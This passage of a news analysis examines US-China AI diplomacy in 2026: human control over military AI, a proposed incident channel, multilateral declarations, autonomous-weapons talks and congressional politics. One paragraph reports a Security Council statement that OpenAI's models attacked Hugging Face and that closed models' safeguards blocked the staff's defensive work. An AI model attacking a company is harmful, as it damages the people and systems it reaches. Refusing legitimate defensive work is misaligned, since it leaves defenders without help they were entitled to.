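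Trump also told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted with Xi's appeal. Trump objects to rules written by many governments but not to an arrangement between two, so his positions are less contradictory than they look. At the Washington press conference he also repeated that whoever wins AI wins. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He is probably right, and Bessent himself says something similar.

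Russia has promised even less. After the two-way meeting, Trump and Xi joined Putin to declare that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan and Gorbachev said this in 1985, and the five main nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports that the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without a timetable, and that Putin said afterwards nobody would be forced to comply. It describes no commitments on AI.

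### What human involvement would rule out

Bessent's account contains two different rules. One requires a person to be involved in "any" military decision, which would cover a single drone. The other forbids AI from acting alone in "major" actions, which might cover only the opening of a campaign. The governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much a person must do, as TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander could approve an operation as a whole or would have to confirm every strike.

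The answer makes a large practical difference. Here are three possible rules, applied to kinds of attack that armies already carry out or could carry out soon:

| Rule | Missile strike on a target that software proposed | Drone that finishes its flight after jamming cuts the pilot's link | Software that hacks back at an intruder within seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves the operation | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
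| A person approves each target | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A person can call off each attack until the end | Allowed only if the missile can be called off | Forbidden | Forbidden |

People ordered the strike that hit the school in Minab, so neither of the looser rules would have prevented it. The strictest rule would forbid the guided drones that Ukraine and Russia both use, so it is unlikely to be adopted. The middle rule looks the most achievable. It would help most in cyber operations, where a machine's mistake could affect another country before anyone had reviewed it.

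Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that automation bias could take hold in wartime if the limits aren't clear. He also thinks there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Officials could write those scenarios now without revealing anything secret, and doing so would be a better use of the next meeting than drafting another statement about human control.

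### Declarations that many governments signed

Larger groups of governments have written much longer texts on AI. None is legally binding, and the United States and China have signed them in no consistent pattern:

| Meeting | Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Military AI | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
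| Seoul, September 2024 | Military AI | Signed | Declined |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI in general | Declined | Signed |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Military AI | Declined | Declined |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI in general | Signed | Signed |

Support has fallen at the meetings on military AI. About 60 countries signed in The Hague and again in Seoul, but only 35 of the 85 countries present signed in A Coruña, Spain. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem there as a prisoner's dilemma, because governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while rivals go ahead.

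In Seoul, China rejected a text that asked governments, among many other things, to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Two months later Xi affirmed much the same principle with Biden, so Beijing evidently did not object to the principle itself. It may have disliked other parts of the text, or it may prefer to make such promises as one of two great powers rather than as one of 60 signatories.

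### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement, and they scheduled a review conference for 16–20 November 2026, the week of the Shenzhen meeting. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a treaty, and Russia has long opposed one. Even if they agreed to start negotiating, a treaty would be years away. Governments that want one could negotiate outside the convention, as they did for landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty.

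China says it supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In a 2022 paper it listed five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that the weapon can learn and expand its own abilities. The ban would apply only to weapons with all five, so it would not cover one that can be switched off. The Pentagon's own directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without defining "appropriate", and American governments of both parties have resisted a new treaty. The United States voted for a 2024 General Assembly resolution on these weapons, which 166 countries supported, but a year later it joined Russia in voting against the next one.

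Both countries could therefore repeat Bessent's formula tomorrow without changing a weapon.

### Who writes the rules for everyone else

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on AI governance that is open to all governments. The first session of the dialogue is planned for Geneva in July 2026. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members, and the United States was one of the two countries that voted against. The dialogue can compare national rules and publish summaries, but it cannot require anything.

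The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, the day before Trump received Xi at the White House. Amodei repeated his call for global coordination, and Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the council that when OpenAI's models attacked his company, his staff tried to defend it with closed American models. Those models' safeguards blocked the staff's work, so they used an open model from China. Roytburg, who reports this, also notes that only a few rich companies could easily meet the safety rules that Amodei and Altman want.

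China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in 2025 and launched it in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. It offers a share in AI to poorer countries that might otherwise depend on a handful of American firms. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety must not become an excuse for denying technology to others. Many governments agree, but the organisation can't do much about the dangers of frontier models because the United States, which leads in developing them, is not a member.

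Britain wants to bring the two camps together. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to his office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and the beneficial use of AI. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, which makes it a better forum for this than Beijing's organisation. But it decides by consensus, and Trump rejects rules of this kind. Burnham may have to choose between keeping a demanding text and weakening it until all three will sign, probably by dropping independent checks first.

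### First steps or symbols

People who see these as first steps can point to the pace of 2026. A single sentence from China in May was followed by a meeting and a promised channel in September, and by November model testing was on the agenda. Godek and Elmgren find that Washington and Beijing can keep talks going when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some practical value in them. An incident channel meets those conditions. The Soviet-American hotline also took five years to go from a suggestion to a working teletype link.

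Sceptics can reply that neither government has yet made a concession, such as stopping a project, changing a weapon or telling the other something embarrassing. Each announcement has also been broader and vaguer than the last, from one nuclear decision in 2024 to "joint guardrails" in 2026, whereas agreements that last have tended to start small and become more exact.

The incident channel is the better candidate for a first step because officials can define its job and it needs few people. It will be real once each country has named a duty officer and the two have exchanged test messages. The human-control understanding and the joint guardrails are still symbolic, but they can be useful. If a Chinese general proposed letting software choose targets unsupervised, a colleague could quote Xi against him. No one knows how often that would work in a system as closed as China's.

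### A new president or a hostile Congress

None of these promises is a treaty, so the next American president could abandon them without anyone's approval. The record suggests that this is a real danger, since the United States signed all three of the declarations in the table from Biden's term but has signed only one of the three from Trump's. China has had the same leader throughout, yet it has still broken off military contacts over Taiwan, and Xi warned Trump about Taiwan again in Shenzhen.

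The promise about nuclear weapons has lasted better. A month after the Lima meeting, Congress wrote a similar principle into the annual defence law, and the policy has lasted beyond Biden's presidency. The hotline's long life also suggests that an AI channel would do better relying on an office that runs it every day than on two presidents who get on well. The Asia Society analysis makes a related point about Washington, where leadership can change every four years.

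The Republicans lost control of Congress in the November elections. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, expects hearings and investigations to complicate policy towards China but not to change it fundamentally. The channel doesn't need a Senate vote, but Congress controls federal spending and has blocked contacts with China before. Since 2011, under presidents of both parties, a clause in its spending laws has barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government without special clearance.

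The new majority's views are mixed, however. Charles Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, called the meeting with Xi and Putin "a historic embarrassment". Another Democrat, Representative Yassamin Ansari, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, which goes far beyond anything Trump and Xi have discussed. Such a Congress might dislike the summits and still pass the law the channel most needs, which would require AI companies to report incidents to the government quickly.

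Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If they let it lapse, the officials who would have to finish setting up the AI channel will also be fighting over tariffs and rare earths.
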